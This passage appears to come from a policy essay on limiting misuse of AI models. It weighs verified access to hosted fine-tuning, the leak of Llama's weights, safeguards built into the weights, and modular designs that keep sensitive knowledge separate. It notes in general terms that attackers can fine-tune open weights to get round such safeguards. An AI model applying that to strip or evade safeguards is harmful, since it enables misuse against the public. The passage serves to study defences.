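Verified access requires a provider that can refuse users. The programmes above control who may use a hosted model, and a fine-tuning service could apply the same checks to its customers. A vaccine laboratory could prove its affiliation before uploading papers on viruses, and the provider could then give only that laboratory access to the resulting model. For specialist knowledge with serious misuses, such as virology or exploit development, this is much better than relying on a safeguard in the weights, which cannot check who is doing the training.

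Restricting access stops working once the weights are public. Meta initially gave its Llama model only to people who applied and accepted its terms, but somebody leaked the weights and they spread through the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues add that if another developer openly releases an equally capable model, attackers can use that instead.

A developer of open weights therefore has to make one decision for all users. For a task with almost no legitimate users, such as producing child sexual abuse images, blocking it in the weights is reasonable even if the safeguard only makes the attack harder. The developer can leave specialist dual-use knowledge out of the open model and offer it through a hosted one. Wybitul describes an untested design that might make this easier, in which each category of sensitive knowledge sits in a separate module of the model. He proposes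 it for hosted models, but a developer could also release the weights without the sensitive modules. Attackers could still try to teach the model the missing knowledge, and researchers without credentials would have to do the same.

Neither approach does much to prevent harms that need only ordinary abilities. Writing a false accusation, altering a photograph to harass someone and guessing a stranger's religion from their posts all rely on skills that millions of people use legitimately. Blocking those skills would ruin a general-purpose model, and it makes no sense to demand a credential from someone who wants to write about a politician or edit a picture. Protection from these harms must come mainly from rules against the act itself, which courts and regulators can enforce only after they find out who did it.
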